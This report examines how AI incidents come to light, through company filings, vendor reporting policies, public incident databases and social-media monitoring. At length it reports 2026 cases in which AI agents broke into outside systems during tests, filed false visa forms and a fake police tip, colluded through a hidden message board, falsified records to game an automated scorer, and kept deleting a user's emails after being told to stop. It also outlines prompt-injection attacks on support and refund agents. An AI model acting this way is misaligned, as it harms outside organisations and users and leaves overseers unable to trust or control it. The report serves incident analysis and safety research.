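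|---|---|---|
| Before and after the incident | 845 | 44.5% |
| Only after | 99 | 5.2% |
| Only before | 7 | 0.4% |
| Neither before nor after | 950 | 50.0% |

Disclosure depended heavily on the kind of harm. Companies disclosed the risk type of 67% of system failures, in which an AI system broke down, made errors or came under attack. They disclosed the risk type of 2% of social system harms, such as damage to the news media or to democratic processes. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60–80%. The filings of Google's parent company, Alphabet, covered the risk type of the first incident but not of the second.

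Allmendinger and colleagues suggest that companies disclose harms that could cost them money. A crash victim can sue a carmaker, but a reader rarely has a claim against a search engine when their newspaper loses its audience. This fits the incentive model, in which harm to others matters to a company only if it costs the company money. The researchers did not observe those costs, so they cannot rule out that companies also left out some costly risks.

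Disclosing a type of risk is different from reporting an incident. In January 2026 Meta warned investors about prompt injection and other problems with AI agents. In April hackers began tricking its AI support assistant into giving them control of other people's Instagram accounts. The study counts this incident as covered, although Meta's next filing changed the relevant passage only in general terms. Companies reported the incident itself in 33 of the 1,901 cases, or fewer than 2%. In another 23 cases they revised an existing warning to refer to the technology, product or harm involved. An earlier study by Chincholikar and Chawla found specific disclosure for 1.3% of incidents.

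Even a very general warning counts as covering an incident. For example, Microsoft's statement that "AI algorithms may be flawed" counts as covering an incident in which its Bing chatbot made things up. Two AI models checked 94 of the incidents that companies had covered both before and after they happened, and each found that the warning described the harm in 89 of them. By one model's count, 43 of those warnings were only general statements about the company's AI or described the harm for a different system.

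Companies also seem to add warnings for reasons other than their own experience. Of the 972 times a company began disclosing a new type of risk, 94% were in 2023 or later, after the release of ChatGPT. Only 6% of the 972 came within a year of an incident of the same type at the same company. The share of incidents involving an undisclosed risk type fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026, but probably more because companies broadened their warnings than because they became more open about incidents.

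The gap between system failures and social system harms also depends partly on how finely the risks are categorised. When the researchers replaced the 24 risk types with seven broader ones, the undisclosed share fell from 98% to 58% for social system harms and stayed at 33% for system failures.

The figure of fewer than 2% covers only reports in SEC filings, and companies sometimes report incidents elsewhere. For example, after an accident in October 2023, the self-driving car company Cruise filed a recall report with the US road-safety regulator. The study also starts from incidents that were already public, so it cannot show how many remain secret. It excludes private companies such as OpenAI, which the databases link to more incidents than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Five companies account for 76% of the matched incidents.

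Companies that only deployed an AI system had disclosed the risk type in advance for 24% of incidents, compared with 58% for companies that only provided one. These filings therefore contain even less about failures at ordinary deployers, such as the furniture retailer.

### Which problems vendors ask outsiders to report

Companies also influence their own records by deciding which reports to invite. Many publish a policy that tells outsiders which weaknesses to report and how, and some pay for valid reports through a bug bounty programme. Piao, Li and Woods studied the policies of 264 AI vendors up to August 2025. They found no public reporting channel at 36% of the vendors, and only 18% mentioned AI-specific problems. The table shows how many times policies included or excluded some common ones.

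| Problem | Included | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Access to data without permission | 9 | 0 |
| Actions beyond a user's permissions | 8 | 0 |
| Copying the model | 9 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaks | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination, or made-up information | 1 | 6 |

To explain the exclusions, eight vendors said that some problems had too little demonstrable impact, seven described them as expected behaviour, and five said they could not reproduce them reliably. OpenAI argued that problems with the model itself "cannot be fixed directly". These are reasonable grounds for refusing to pay a bounty, because a vendor could not afford to reward everyone who receives a wrong answer.

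The reasons for keeping incident reports private are weaker grounds for not collecting them at all. Piao and colleagues found that discrimination, toxic content and misinformation made up 41% of the incidents they took from the AI Incident Database, though reporting bias may have distorted that figure. Only 5% of vendors invited reports of such problems. Piao and colleagues recommend that vendors at least track them through a separate channel.

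A vendor's policy does not always show what it does in practice. Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, has fixed a weakness involving prompt injection, although its policy does not mention AI weaknesses. Eight vendors direct reports of AI problems to another channel, such as an online form, without offering a reward. The counts in the table are also small, and the sample leaves out companies that only install a chatbot on their website. Even when a vendor accepts a report, it keeps the record in its own files and decides whether to share it.

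### Whether anonymity would be enough

One counterargument is that much AI incident data is less sensitive than data about ordinary breaches, and that companies can remove the identifying details. For example, a report about a chatbot that invented a discount does not have to explain how a thief got into the company's network, as a useful breach report may. Gekker and colleagues propose anonymisation, combined statistics and restricted access, but they leave others to develop these methods and do not present them as tested.

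The vendors' policies offer some support for this reply. Amazon says that problems such as hallucination may have no clear effect on security. If so, a vendor would struggle to argue that a record of such a problem would help attackers. The vendor might still fear a lawsuit from a customer who relied on the false information.

Whether the retailer could share a useful anonymous report depends on what caused the wrong refunds. If Friday's model update had caused them, other shops would need the model version, the date of the update, the type of task and the size of the loss. These details would not identify the retailer, because many other shops use the same model. But if the delivery note was the cause, other shops would want the hidden instructions, which would also help an attacker, and the name of the connector, which might identify the retailer if few shops use it. Without those two details,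 the report would be safe to share but would give other shops little to act on. Removing the retailer's name would also not protect its own files, because a court could order it to hand them over if the eleven customers sued.

Anonymity can also reduce the cost of sharing but still leave it higher than the benefit to the organisation. In the example with ten retailers, suppose anonymity prevents the loss of sales and cuts the risk of a lawsuit from 1% to 0.2%. The expected cost of a report falls from $20,000 to $6,000, but the retailer's own benefit is still only $3,000, so it keeps the record to itself. If a standard form also reduced the lawyer's fee from $4,000 to $500, the expected cost would fall to $2,500 and the retailer would gain from sharing. Trout and colleagues recommend that governments clarify liability and make voluntary reporting easier, which would address both the lawsuit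 risk and the lawyer's fee.

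## How long it took for the 2026 breaches by AI agents to become known

In 2026 AI developers disclosed that their agents had, on several occasions, reached the systems of outside organisations during training or testing. Most incident records stay private, but dates are available for many of these cases. They show how long it took the developer, the affected organisation and the public to learn of an event, and whether the delay came from a failure to notice it or a decision not to disclose it.

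### The delay in each case

The brackets in the table show the time since each event. Where only the month is public, they show the shortest and longest possible delay. Anthropic develops the Claude models.

| Event | Developer's discovery | Notice to the affected party | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude submits 19 US visa applications, August 2025 | Late September 2026 (about 13 months) | 8 October 2026 (403–433 days) | 9 October 2026 (404–434 days) |
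| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 breaks into an outside system, January 2026 | August 2026 (about 7 months) | Unknown | September 2026 (about 8 months) |
| Claude models break into three organisations' systems, from April 2026 | 21–30 July (82–120 days for the earliest) | Unknown | 30 July (91–120 days for the earliest) |
| Claude submits one more visa application, May 2026 | Late September (about 4 months) | 8 October (130–160 days) | 9 October (131–161 days) |
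| Australian Medicare portal, June 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| OpenAI agents break into Hugging Face, 11–13 July 2026 | 20 July (9 days) | 20 July (9 days) | 16 July by Hugging Face, which did not know whose agents they were (5 days); 21 July by OpenAI (10 days) |
| Claude Mythos 5 takes unauthorised actions in a UK AI Security Institute test, July 2026 | Unknown | Unknown | 4 August (4–34 days) |
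| Claude sends police a false murder tip, 18 July 2026 | 28 September (72 days) | 7 October (81 days) | 9 October (83 days) |
| Claude bypasses a paywall on Georgia voting data, date unknown | Unknown | About 3 weeks before disclosure | Date unknown |
| Meta case, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Google case, date unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

The 19 visa applications took the longest to become known, but sources disagree on when they were filed. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) attributes the August 2025 date to a State Department official. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ* relies on foreign press reports and gives the date as August 2026, which would mean that Anthropic told the department 38 to 68 days later. The official's date seems more reliable, though both articles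 are second-hand. Anthropic discovered these incidents in late September, according to the White House statement in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Reveals Claude AI Model Went Rogue, Submitted Fake Tip To Police*. The department processed none of the applications because the forms were incomplete.

The false tip has the clearest dates. A Claude model invented a sighting near an unsolved murder and submitted it through a website in Philadelphia, where a spam filter stopped it before detectives saw it. PJ Media reports that Anthropic found the tip after 72 days and told the police nine days later. Almost nine tenths of the 81-day delay therefore passed before Anthropic noticed the tip.

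The same is true of the three break-ins that began in April. Anthropic had the transcripts, step-by-step records of what a model did, but did not know what they contained until it searched them in late July. At least 82 days passed before it discovered the earliest break-in, and at most nine more before it told the public.

Anthropic told the White House and the office of Georgia's secretary of state that Claude had obtained vote counts without permission. According to a source cited in The New Republic's *Claude Spontaneously Accesses Key Swing State’s Voter Data*, federal officials urged the state office to make this public, but it did not. The incident became public roughly three weeks after the notice, when Anthropic confirmed it to a news outlet.

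In the cases with usable dates, developers took longer to notice an incident than to tell anyone once they had noticed it. Better searches of their own records would have shortened most of these delays more than stronger incentives to report would have. However, the table leaves out any incidents that companies found and hid, so it cannot show how common that is.

For the same reason, these delays are not evidence about cases that are still unknown. Including recent events also makes delays look shorter than they are. If a developer takes 14 months to discover something its agent did in July 2026, the case will become known in September 2027, so the table currently includes only the events from that month that were discovered quickly.

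The number of known cases also grew each time Anthropic searched more widely. It first searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests and found three break-ins. It later searched transcripts it had missed and found the January break-in. It then looked at other kinds of test, including some in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access, and found the visa forms and the police tip. A developer that has disclosed no incidents may have had none, or may not have searched for them.

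Outsiders sometimes find traces of agent activity that a developer has not reported. OpenAI disclosed in September that its agents had interacted in unintended ways with the websites of US agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Census Bureau. The Insider's *ИИ-модель Anthropic отправила в полицию ложную наводку по делу об убийстве* reports that Transluce, an outside research laboratory, also recorded a crude, unsuccessful attack on the Education Department's website by agents it believed were linked to OpenAI.

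### What the victim's and the developer's records showed

The Hugging Face breach has the fullest record because the victim, the developer and outside investigators all published accounts. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, reported that the company had detected an intrusion earlier that week. Its log of more than 17,000 events showed which internal datasets and credentials the intruder had reached, and that an AI agent system had carried out the attack. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, quotes the company's later reconstruction of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July.

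Hugging Face could not tell from the log whose agents had broken in. It also could not tell whether the attacker had used a commercial model with its safety rules bypassed or an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Safety filters slowed the investigation too. When staff submitted the log to commercial AI models for analysis, the filters blocked it because it contained real attack commands, so the staff used an open-weight model instead.

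According to a technical report by OpenAI, the company responded to the disclosure as a customer, contacting Hugging Face on 17 July to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data. Two days later, a monitoring tool raised an alert about agents inside OpenAI's own research systems. On 20 July, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and asked Hugging Face to replace the credentials. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), which is based on a talk OpenAI gave at a security conference, dates OpenAI's question about its data to 16 July instead.

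Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials because its attacker had taken them. It had also come across the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Each company had records that the other needed, and they worked out who was responsible on the day they compared them. By then Hugging Face's disclosure had been public for four days.

OpenAI's records also contained earlier warnings. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and reaching the internet when it should not have. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which responders traced to agents taking a cybersecurity test. On-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of an internal service that supplies software packages. OpenAI took the service offline, rebuilt it and resumed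 cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the breach of Hugging Face began.

OpenAI concedes that some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response. It also says that the leaders responsible for incident response either did not know about the message board at the time of the July outage or did not grasp its significance. The date of OpenAI's discovery therefore depends on whose knowledge counts. OpenAI told Hugging Face 55 days after the first sighting by any team, although the July breach did not start until day 46 of that period.

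On 26 May, agents had also used Hugging Face customers' credentials to create files on the platform. OpenAI found no evidence that this was connected to the July breach. It is unknown when Hugging Face learned of the May incident.

The public learned about the breach in stages. OpenAI disclosed it on 21 July and described the message board at the conference on 5 August. On 26 August, 46 days after the breach began and 92 days after the first sighting, OpenAI published a technical report that set out the missed warnings (Axios, *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach*, 2026). In September, independent investigators found that OpenAI's agents had communicated through more than ten previously undisclosed websites, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Missed Fourth Claude Network Breakout*.

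### What the outside investigators added and could not establish

OpenAI invited two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. The three worked at OpenAI's offices for six days without payment from the company. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) is based on their analysis of about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the message board. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another had exchanged over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

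Fortune (2026) reported on 29 July that the agents were looking for answers to their test in Hugging Face's datasets, but Wijk and colleagues later concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Many had received tasks that could not be solved in the required way. The test's designers estimate that this problem affects 30–40% of its targets.

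The right precaution depends on why agents break out. If they do it to steal answers, a developer should guard the answers. If they do it because a task is impossible, guarding the answers would not remove the cause, so the developer should look for impossible tasks before starting a test. Neither Hugging Face's log nor the dates in OpenAI's report would have been enough to choose between these explanations, because the evidence was in the agents' written reasoning.

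The evidence had several gaps. Wijk and colleagues estimate that they had slightly more than 90% of the relevant agents' activity on the message board. In at least 7% of the transcripts, agents had falsified entries as experiments while looking for ways to trick the automated scorer. The investigators found only small, obvious falsifications but could not rule out subtler ones. They also could not run the main model involved. There was too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them.

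OpenAI also limited the investigation to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which excluded the May warning and the 19 July attack on OpenAI's own systems. Almost all the data came from 7 July or later. OpenAI also excluded the questions of whether the breach was part of a wider pattern, how training had produced the behaviour, and whether its safeguards and response were adequate. It could remove non-public information from the published text, though the investigators state that this removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it.

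They did not see OpenAI's technical report before publication or check its claims, so OpenAI's account of what its staff knew in May, June and early July is unverified. The account is fairly credible because its admissions embarrass the company, but it does not rule out other warnings.

METR has since described the access a fuller investigation would need. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, this includes interviewing staff, running the models, and searching training data to count how often similar incidents occurred. Such a count could add an estimate of frequency to the detailed description of one breach, at least for one developer's training runs.

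Anthropic later agreed to give METR broader access, including to transcripts from outside the period of its incidents and to staff with permission to share confidential information. While collecting transcripts under this agreement in August, before METR had reported anything, Anthropic found the set that its July search had missed, which included the January break-in.

### The shared contractor and whether a warning would have helped

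All three break-ins that Anthropic disclosed in July happened during tests run with the security contractor Irregular, which also helped lead the ranking of AI security priorities. A misunderstanding between the two companies left the test environment connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026). If either company had noticed the first break-in immediately, it could have disconnected the environment before any later test.

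It is less clear whether a warning would have protected other laboratories. Dubach, in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, notes that OpenAI described incidents involving Irregular and the UK AI Security Institute as separate from the Hugging Face breach. This does not establish whether OpenAI's models were involved, when the incidents happened, or whether the same connection was at fault. A Meta model also hacked a real company during a safety test, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*, but it is unknown whether Irregular ran that test.

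Irregular works for several AI companies, so it was well placed to warn others, though a confidentiality clause might have stopped it. Anthropic states in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) that it found the break-ins by reviewing its transcripts, a search it began after OpenAI's disclosure of 21 July. On that account, Anthropic did not yet know about the break-ins in April, so it could not have shared them then. Whether Irregular saw any signs earlier is unknown.

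OpenAI could have shared its first sighting on 26 May, and Anthropic's later response suggests that this would have been useful. Within nine days of OpenAI's disclosure in July, Anthropic had searched its tests and published the three incidents. If OpenAI had gone public on 26 May and Anthropic had reacted as quickly, the earliest break-in would have become known by 4 June, 56 days sooner than it did.

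That estimate is optimistic, because Anthropic might not have searched at all. News of an agent using a message board would have seemed much less urgent than news of a breach at a well-known company, and OpenAI's own staff did not think the June alert was serious enough to stop a test.

OpenAI did quickly tell JFrog, the company that makes the package service's software, about the flaw agents had used to take over the service. It reported the flaw on 6 July, the day after it discovered the takeover. Two days later, agents reached the internet through a different flaw in the same software. Reporting a vulnerability helps to close one way out, but these agents kept looking for others. OpenAI could have prevented the Hugging Face breach without an outside warning by keeping the tests switched off after 5 July until it understood what the agents were doing.

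## What public incident databases collect and what they miss

The breaches of 2026 became public because companies and government bodies announced them. Outsiders learn of most other AI incidents from news reports, which public databases collect.

Three of the best-known public incident databases are the AI Incident Database, the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, and the AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies (AIAAIC) Repository. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database with human editors, while the OECD's monitor relies on language models. The AIAAIC Repository has a wider scope because it includes controversies, which need not involve any harm.

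### From a news story to an entry

An entry in the AI Incident Database begins when somebody submits a document, usually a news article. According to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*, 123 named contributors had made 4,932 of the 5,866 submissions by mid-2026. Most contributors came across articles in their ordinary reading rather than by searching for them, so the contents of the database depend heavily on what a small group of people read.

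Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, explain what happens next. An editor asks five questions about the submission:

- Does it describe a specific event?
- Does it show that an AI system was involved, even if nobody knows the exact model?
- Did the system help to cause the event?
- Did the event do harm, or come close to it?
- Does at least one source support the essential facts?

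To judge cause, the editor considers whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system. A leak of data collected for AI training does not count as caused by AI if ordinary access controls were at fault. A chatbot outage does not count as harm unless it has serious consequences, even if thousands of users complain.

The editor then searches the existing entries. If an article covers a known event, the editor adds it as another report under the same incident. A new event may count as a "variant" of an old one if it involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. Otherwise the editor creates a new incident, writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, and names the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the system if the sources identify them. The published entry records an allegation, because the editors do not judge whether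 every claim is true.

The OECD's monitor automates these steps. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes the process as of September 2025. A news service called Event Registry processes over 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event. About 1,000 groups a day concern AI. A small language model discards the groups that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, hazards and unrelated events. The models then classify each article, and the event gets the most common label among its articles.

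Another model uses three of the articles to write the title, the summary and details such as severity and country. The software picks out the ten existing entries with the most similar summaries, and a model checks whether the new entry duplicates any of them. The OECD does not independently verify the stories.

The OECD's monitor adds articles to an event for only four days, so an article months later about a resulting lawsuit is likely to become a separate incident. The AI Incident Database's editors would attach the lawsuit to the original event, but they work by hand and can be years behind. In September 2026 they added a case that a local television station had reported in October 2022, in which a Kansas police lieutenant had used a licence-plate reader to track his estranged wife.

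### How large the databases are

Published database sizes are easy to confuse because some are counts of reports and others are counts of incidents. A report is a source document, such as an article, and an incident is an event that one or more reports describe. The earliest count below comes from *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024). *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* quotes the March 2026 count from a tracker run by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and the mid-2026 counts come from *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*.

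| Database | Date | Incidents | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | September 2024 | Over 750 | Over 3,000 |
| AI Incident Database | March 2026 | 1,366 | 5,499 |
| AI Incident Database | Mid-2026 | 1,460 | Not given |
| OECD monitor | Mid-2026 | 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards | Not given |

Even report counts may not be comparable. The pragmatic framework also uses a downloaded copy of the AI Incident Database, with 1,405 incidents and 6,787 reports. That copy has 39 more incidents but 1,288 more reports than the March count, which suggests that the two counts were made under different rules.

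An incident database's identification numbers are a poor guide to its size. On 21 September 2026, the AI Incident Database's *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database* page displayed incident 1697 and report 7977. The highest incident number can exceed the number of incidents because editors retire one number when they merge two entries for the same event.

Merging databases does not produce an agreed total either. Allmendinger and colleagues took 9,001 incidents from three databases, fewer than the OECD's monitor alone listed in mid-2026.

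### One entry and a security team's questions

On 14 August 2026 the Australian broadcaster ABC reported that an AI scribe, a tool that writes up medical appointments, had falsely recorded that a patient used psychedelic mushrooms. The AI Incident Database added the case on 18 September as incident 1695.

Suppose a hospital wants to buy a similar tool, and its security team consults the entry. The table compares the team's questions with the entry's title, the opening of ABC's story and the standard fields that editors fill in.

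| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What went wrong? | The scribe put a false claim of illegal drug use in a medical record |
| Who was harmed? | One patient, who suffered a lot of stress |
| Which product was it? | There is a field for this, which editors fill in if a source names the product |
| Which version of the model? | No separate field |
| How had the clinic configured it? | No field |
| Which controls were in place? | No field, so it may be unclear whether the doctor had to approve the notes |
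| What caused the error? | Optional classifications only |
| How much did it cost? | No field for a sum |

The team would particularly want to know the cause. ABC opens by saying both that AI does not always hear correctly and that the scribe made the claim up. If the tool misheard a word, the hospital could look for better speech recognition, but that would not help if the tool heard correctly and a language model invented the claim while summarising.

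Editors can add a classification that links an incident to technical causes, such as too little training data, and state how confident they are. But *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* found that editors use these optional classifications inconsistently and that most reports contain only basic details. A news story attached to an entry may answer some of the team's other questions, though few reporters see a clinic's software settings.

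The screening rules also exclude evidence about controls that work. Atherton and McGregor count it as near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the problem and shuts itself down. The database would normally also leave out an attack that a filter blocks. These rules make sense for a record of harm, but a security team choosing a filter to buy would learn mostly about cases where protection failed.

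### Which incidents reach the record

An event has to pass six filters before it appears in a public database, according to *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring*. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved and make a record that survives. The record must then reach someone who reports it, the database must pick up the report, and the event must fit the database's definition of an incident.

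Small differences at each filter add up to large differences in the record. As a hypothetical example, suppose a popular chatbot's shocking answer has an 80% chance of passing each of six filters, and a quiet error in a company's accounts department has a 40% chance. About 26% of the shocking answers would reach the database, but only 0.4% of the accounting errors. A shocking answer would be 64 times as likely to appear, although it was only twice as likely to pass any one filter.

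This reporting bias favours several kinds of incident:

- **Newsworthy harm.** Journalists prefer sudden, dramatic or novel events with a clear victim. A fatal crash of a self-driving car is a story in itself, while slow harm spread thinly over many people may never become one.
- **Events reported in English.** Some contributors to the AI Incident Database use translation tools, and it does contain entries based on German articles. But if a lender's AI model penalised certain postcodes in a country with little English-language press, the case would probably never reach it.
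- **Large companies.** A mistake by a famous firm interests more readers than the same mistake by an unknown one. This may be one reason why so few companies dominated the filings study, though large companies also have more users who can be harmed.
- **Visible consumer products.** Anyone can post a screenshot of a public chatbot. Few outsiders see the software that sorts a company's invoices.

The furniture retailer's errors that weekend would be unlikely to enter a public incident database. A customer who received another person's address might tell a newspaper, but customers who received refunds they were not owed would have little reason to complain.

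Researchers have mostly inferred these biases from how news works, and nobody has measured an incident's chance of passing each filter. The evidence that the databases miss many incidents is stronger. US rules require companies to report certain crashes of self-driving vehicles, and the road-safety regulator's records contain 1,021 crashes with injury or property damage for 2025 alone. That number is 70% as large as the AI Incident Database's mid-2026 total for incidents of all kinds, from all countries and years. Some of the 1,021 may be repeat reports of the same crash, but too few to change this conclusion.

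Private harm is even less visible. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* estimates that in 2025 chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in about 4 million conversations with US users. The estimate is probably too high, because it applies OpenAI's failure rate on difficult test conversations to all conversations about suicide and self-harm. But even if the true number were a hundred times smaller, the two databases would have missed nearly all of these conversations, because together they can have contained only a handful of individual cases.

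### Why the number of entries grows

The number of entries can grow because people use AI more, because journalists cover more of the incidents, or because each use has become more likely to cause harm. For example, if AI use doubled and the press covered a 50% larger share of incidents, the number of entries would double even though each use had become a third less likely to cause harm.

The databases' own practices also affect how fast they grow. In November 2024 the OECD replaced older machine-learning techniques with language models, and it has been relabelling earlier entries to match. The AI Incident Database accepts or rejects reports under a "growing rule set", so an event that editors rejected in one year might qualify in another. The database also grows without any new failure when editors add old events, as they did with the Kansas case.

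*Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*, a paper based on the OECD's monitor, tracks each of 14 themes as a share of media coverage. This removes the effect of a general rise in reporting about AI, but it also makes each theme's share depend on coverage of the others. The share for privacy could fall while privacy incidents became more common, if coverage of deepfakes grew faster than coverage of privacy.

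*A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* proposes starting with a precise question that specifies who or what is at risk, what exposes them to that risk, which harmful event to count, and over what period. The analyst then compares the change in harm with the change in exposure to decide whether the risk per use is rising or falling. If the evidence is too weak, the analyst should answer "unclassifiable". The databases provide only a minimum estimate of the amount of harm.

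The paper's search for chatbot conversations about suicide and self-harm shows how much incident counts depend on what qualifies as a case. The OECD's monitor contained 8 matching entries for 2024 and 77 for 2025, almost a tenfold increase. Removing duplicates and general articles about the problem left one individual case in 2024 and three in 2025. In the AI Incident Database, matches rose from 2 to 12, but three of the 12 were safety tests and three were general stories, which left six individual cases. After cleaning, both databases show a threefold increase, but the numbers are too small to establish a trend.

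General stories can distort estimates of harm even more than they distort the number of entries. The researchers used a language model to estimate how many cases each entry in the AI Incident Database covered. The estimated total for 2025 was between 10,014 and 110,025 cases, and two general stories accounted for almost all of them.

The method works worst for deliberate harm, because attackers do not announce how often they try and victims seldom report failed attempts. The researchers could not classify trends in AI-enabled cyberattacks on large financial companies or in deepfake scams.

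### What people want from the data and cannot get

Between January and April 2026, the same researchers consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and safety to find out who would use such an analysis, interviewing 31 by video and getting written answers from 11. Interviewees in several sectors relied on news alerts, personal contacts and occasional searches, which gave them individual stories but no reliable way to tell whether a kind of incident was becoming more common. Outside the project's own aims, participants most often asked for more data that they could filter and sort. The OECD's website, for instance, lets users download only 100 results at a time.

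Needs differed by sector. Compliance teams in finance relied on news links colleagues shared, and wanted trend data for their sector to support security reviews and insurance decisions. Consultants wanted evidence to justify spending on AI governance and a standard way to classify incidents. Campaign groups wanted to show decision-makers that a harm was growing. Government staff said even a minimum figure would help them assess risks. The two healthcare specialists could use existing frameworks to identify risks, but not to rank them by how common they were.

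The researchers also surveyed 44 people, 29 of whom had taken part in the consultations. The table shows how many gave each answer.

| Sector | People | Better methods for tracking change are "greatly needed" | Easy to know which harms are increasing | Hard to know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Industry and commerce | 19 | 14 | 10 | 5 |
| Research and academia | 14 | 8 | 7 | 4 |
| Policy and civil society | 11 | 7 | 6 | 4 |

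The last two columns seem to contradict the paper's text. The paper reports that respondents found it hard to know which risks were increasing, but by its printed scale 23 found this easy and only 13 found it hard. The scale may be reversed, since the interviews do describe difficulty. If it is correct, many people believe they already know the trends, which would be worrying given how little they can learn about them from the news.

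The enthusiasm for better methods is also weaker evidence than it looks. Most of the people surveyed had already heard the case for the project, because the consultations opened with an overview of its aims. Only one respondent worked in technology, and hardly any seem to represent ordinary deployers such as the furniture retailer.

### Collecting posts instead of news stories

Social media is another public source besides news. In *Scheming in the wild*, Shaffer Shane, Mylius and Hobbs (2026) searched posts on X for signs of scheming, which they define as the covert pursuit of goals that conflict with what an AI system's developers or users want. They also counted behaviour that was only covert or only in conflict with those wishes. In one case, an agent deleted or archived hundreds of emails while its user repeatedly told it to stop.

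They looked for posts that mentioned AI, contained words suggesting scheming or alarm, and included an image or a link to a shared chatbot conversation. A cheap language model discarded obviously irrelevant posts. A stronger one, Claude Opus 4.6, then read the rest and scored the evidence in each from 0 to 9. Posts that scored at least 5 counted as credible. Finally, they grouped posts about the same event.

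| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Posts collected, 12 October 2025 to 12 March 2026 | 3,391,950 |
| Left after the first screening | 183,420 |
| Scored 5 or more | 895 |
| Separate incidents | 698 |

This approach finds technical failures that newspapers would not cover. Shaffer Shane and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database held only a small fraction of their cases, which is unsurprising because many involved little or no lasting harm. The approach may also be faster, because software can collect a post within minutes.

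False positives are the main problem. A user can fake a screenshot, exaggerate, or mistake an ordinary error for deception. Some cases rest partly on the AI system's description of its own misbehaviour, which may be as unreliable as its other output. The researchers instructed the scoring model to be conservative, but 516 of the 698 incidents received the lowest passing score of 5, which means that the evidence is incomplete or raises doubts about credibility, or that the behaviour was minor.

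In a test on 52 selected posts, Claude's scores agreed with the reviewers' joint scores slightly better than the two human reviewers agreed with each other. But a test that small could easily miss a low error rate, and even a low rate would matter here. Fewer than 1 in 200 of the screened posts counted as credible, so if Claude had wrongly accepted just 1 in 400 of the others, about half of the 895 accepted posts would be false.

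The number of incidents rose 4.9-fold, from 65 in the first month to 319 in the last, while the number of screened posts rose only 1.7-fold. Several new agent products appeared in the same period, so users may have given agents more work or become better at documenting the agents' failures. Shaffer Shane and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate these explanations from a greater tendency of agents to scheme, because they do not know how many interactions took place. Their method also has a reporting bias, since many X users are technology professionals, and confidentiality rules may prevent employees from posting about their work.

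### What a single case can prove

The AI Incident Database's stated purpose is to help researchers and developers avoid repeating bad outcomes. Defenders of incident databases can reply that the databases were never meant to measure how often failures occur. One well-documented case shows that a failure is possible, and it remains useful however many similar cases are missing.

In a press release by Trustible (2026), the database's founder, Sean McGregor, says companies can base their decisions on "demonstrated risks". Trustible sells AI governance software, sponsors the database, and alerts customers when an incident involves a model or vendor on their list. It has a commercial reason to praise the data, but the argument does not depend on Trustible's claims.

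The furniture retailer could use the databases in this way. Atherton and McGregor give the example of a security incident in which somebody manipulates a support chatbot into handing over control of an account. The retailer's engineers could try the same trick on their refund agent. If it worked, they would have found a weakness, even without knowing how often other shops suffer such attacks. If it failed, they would have learned less, because a short description may omit the detail that made the original attack succeed.

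This is a good reason to use the databases as a source of tests and warnings, but not to rank risks by them. If the security manager bought defences against the three kinds of failure with the most entries, she would be ranking her risks largely by press coverage.

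## What case libraries, vulnerability lists and surveys show about attacks

Public incident databases are a poor source on attacks. Bieringer and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database mostly covers subjects other than security. Security teams can also use case study libraries, lists of known weaknesses, and company surveys, but people who use these sources often call both researchers' tests and crimes "attacks".

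### Four kinds of evidence about attacks

The furniture retailer's security manager might read that attackers can make an AI agent pay refunds by hiding instructions in a delivery note. That claim could rest on any of four kinds of evidence.

| Kind of evidence | What happened | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory demonstration | Researchers built a refund agent and tricked it with a delivery note | Whether the trick works on products that shops use |
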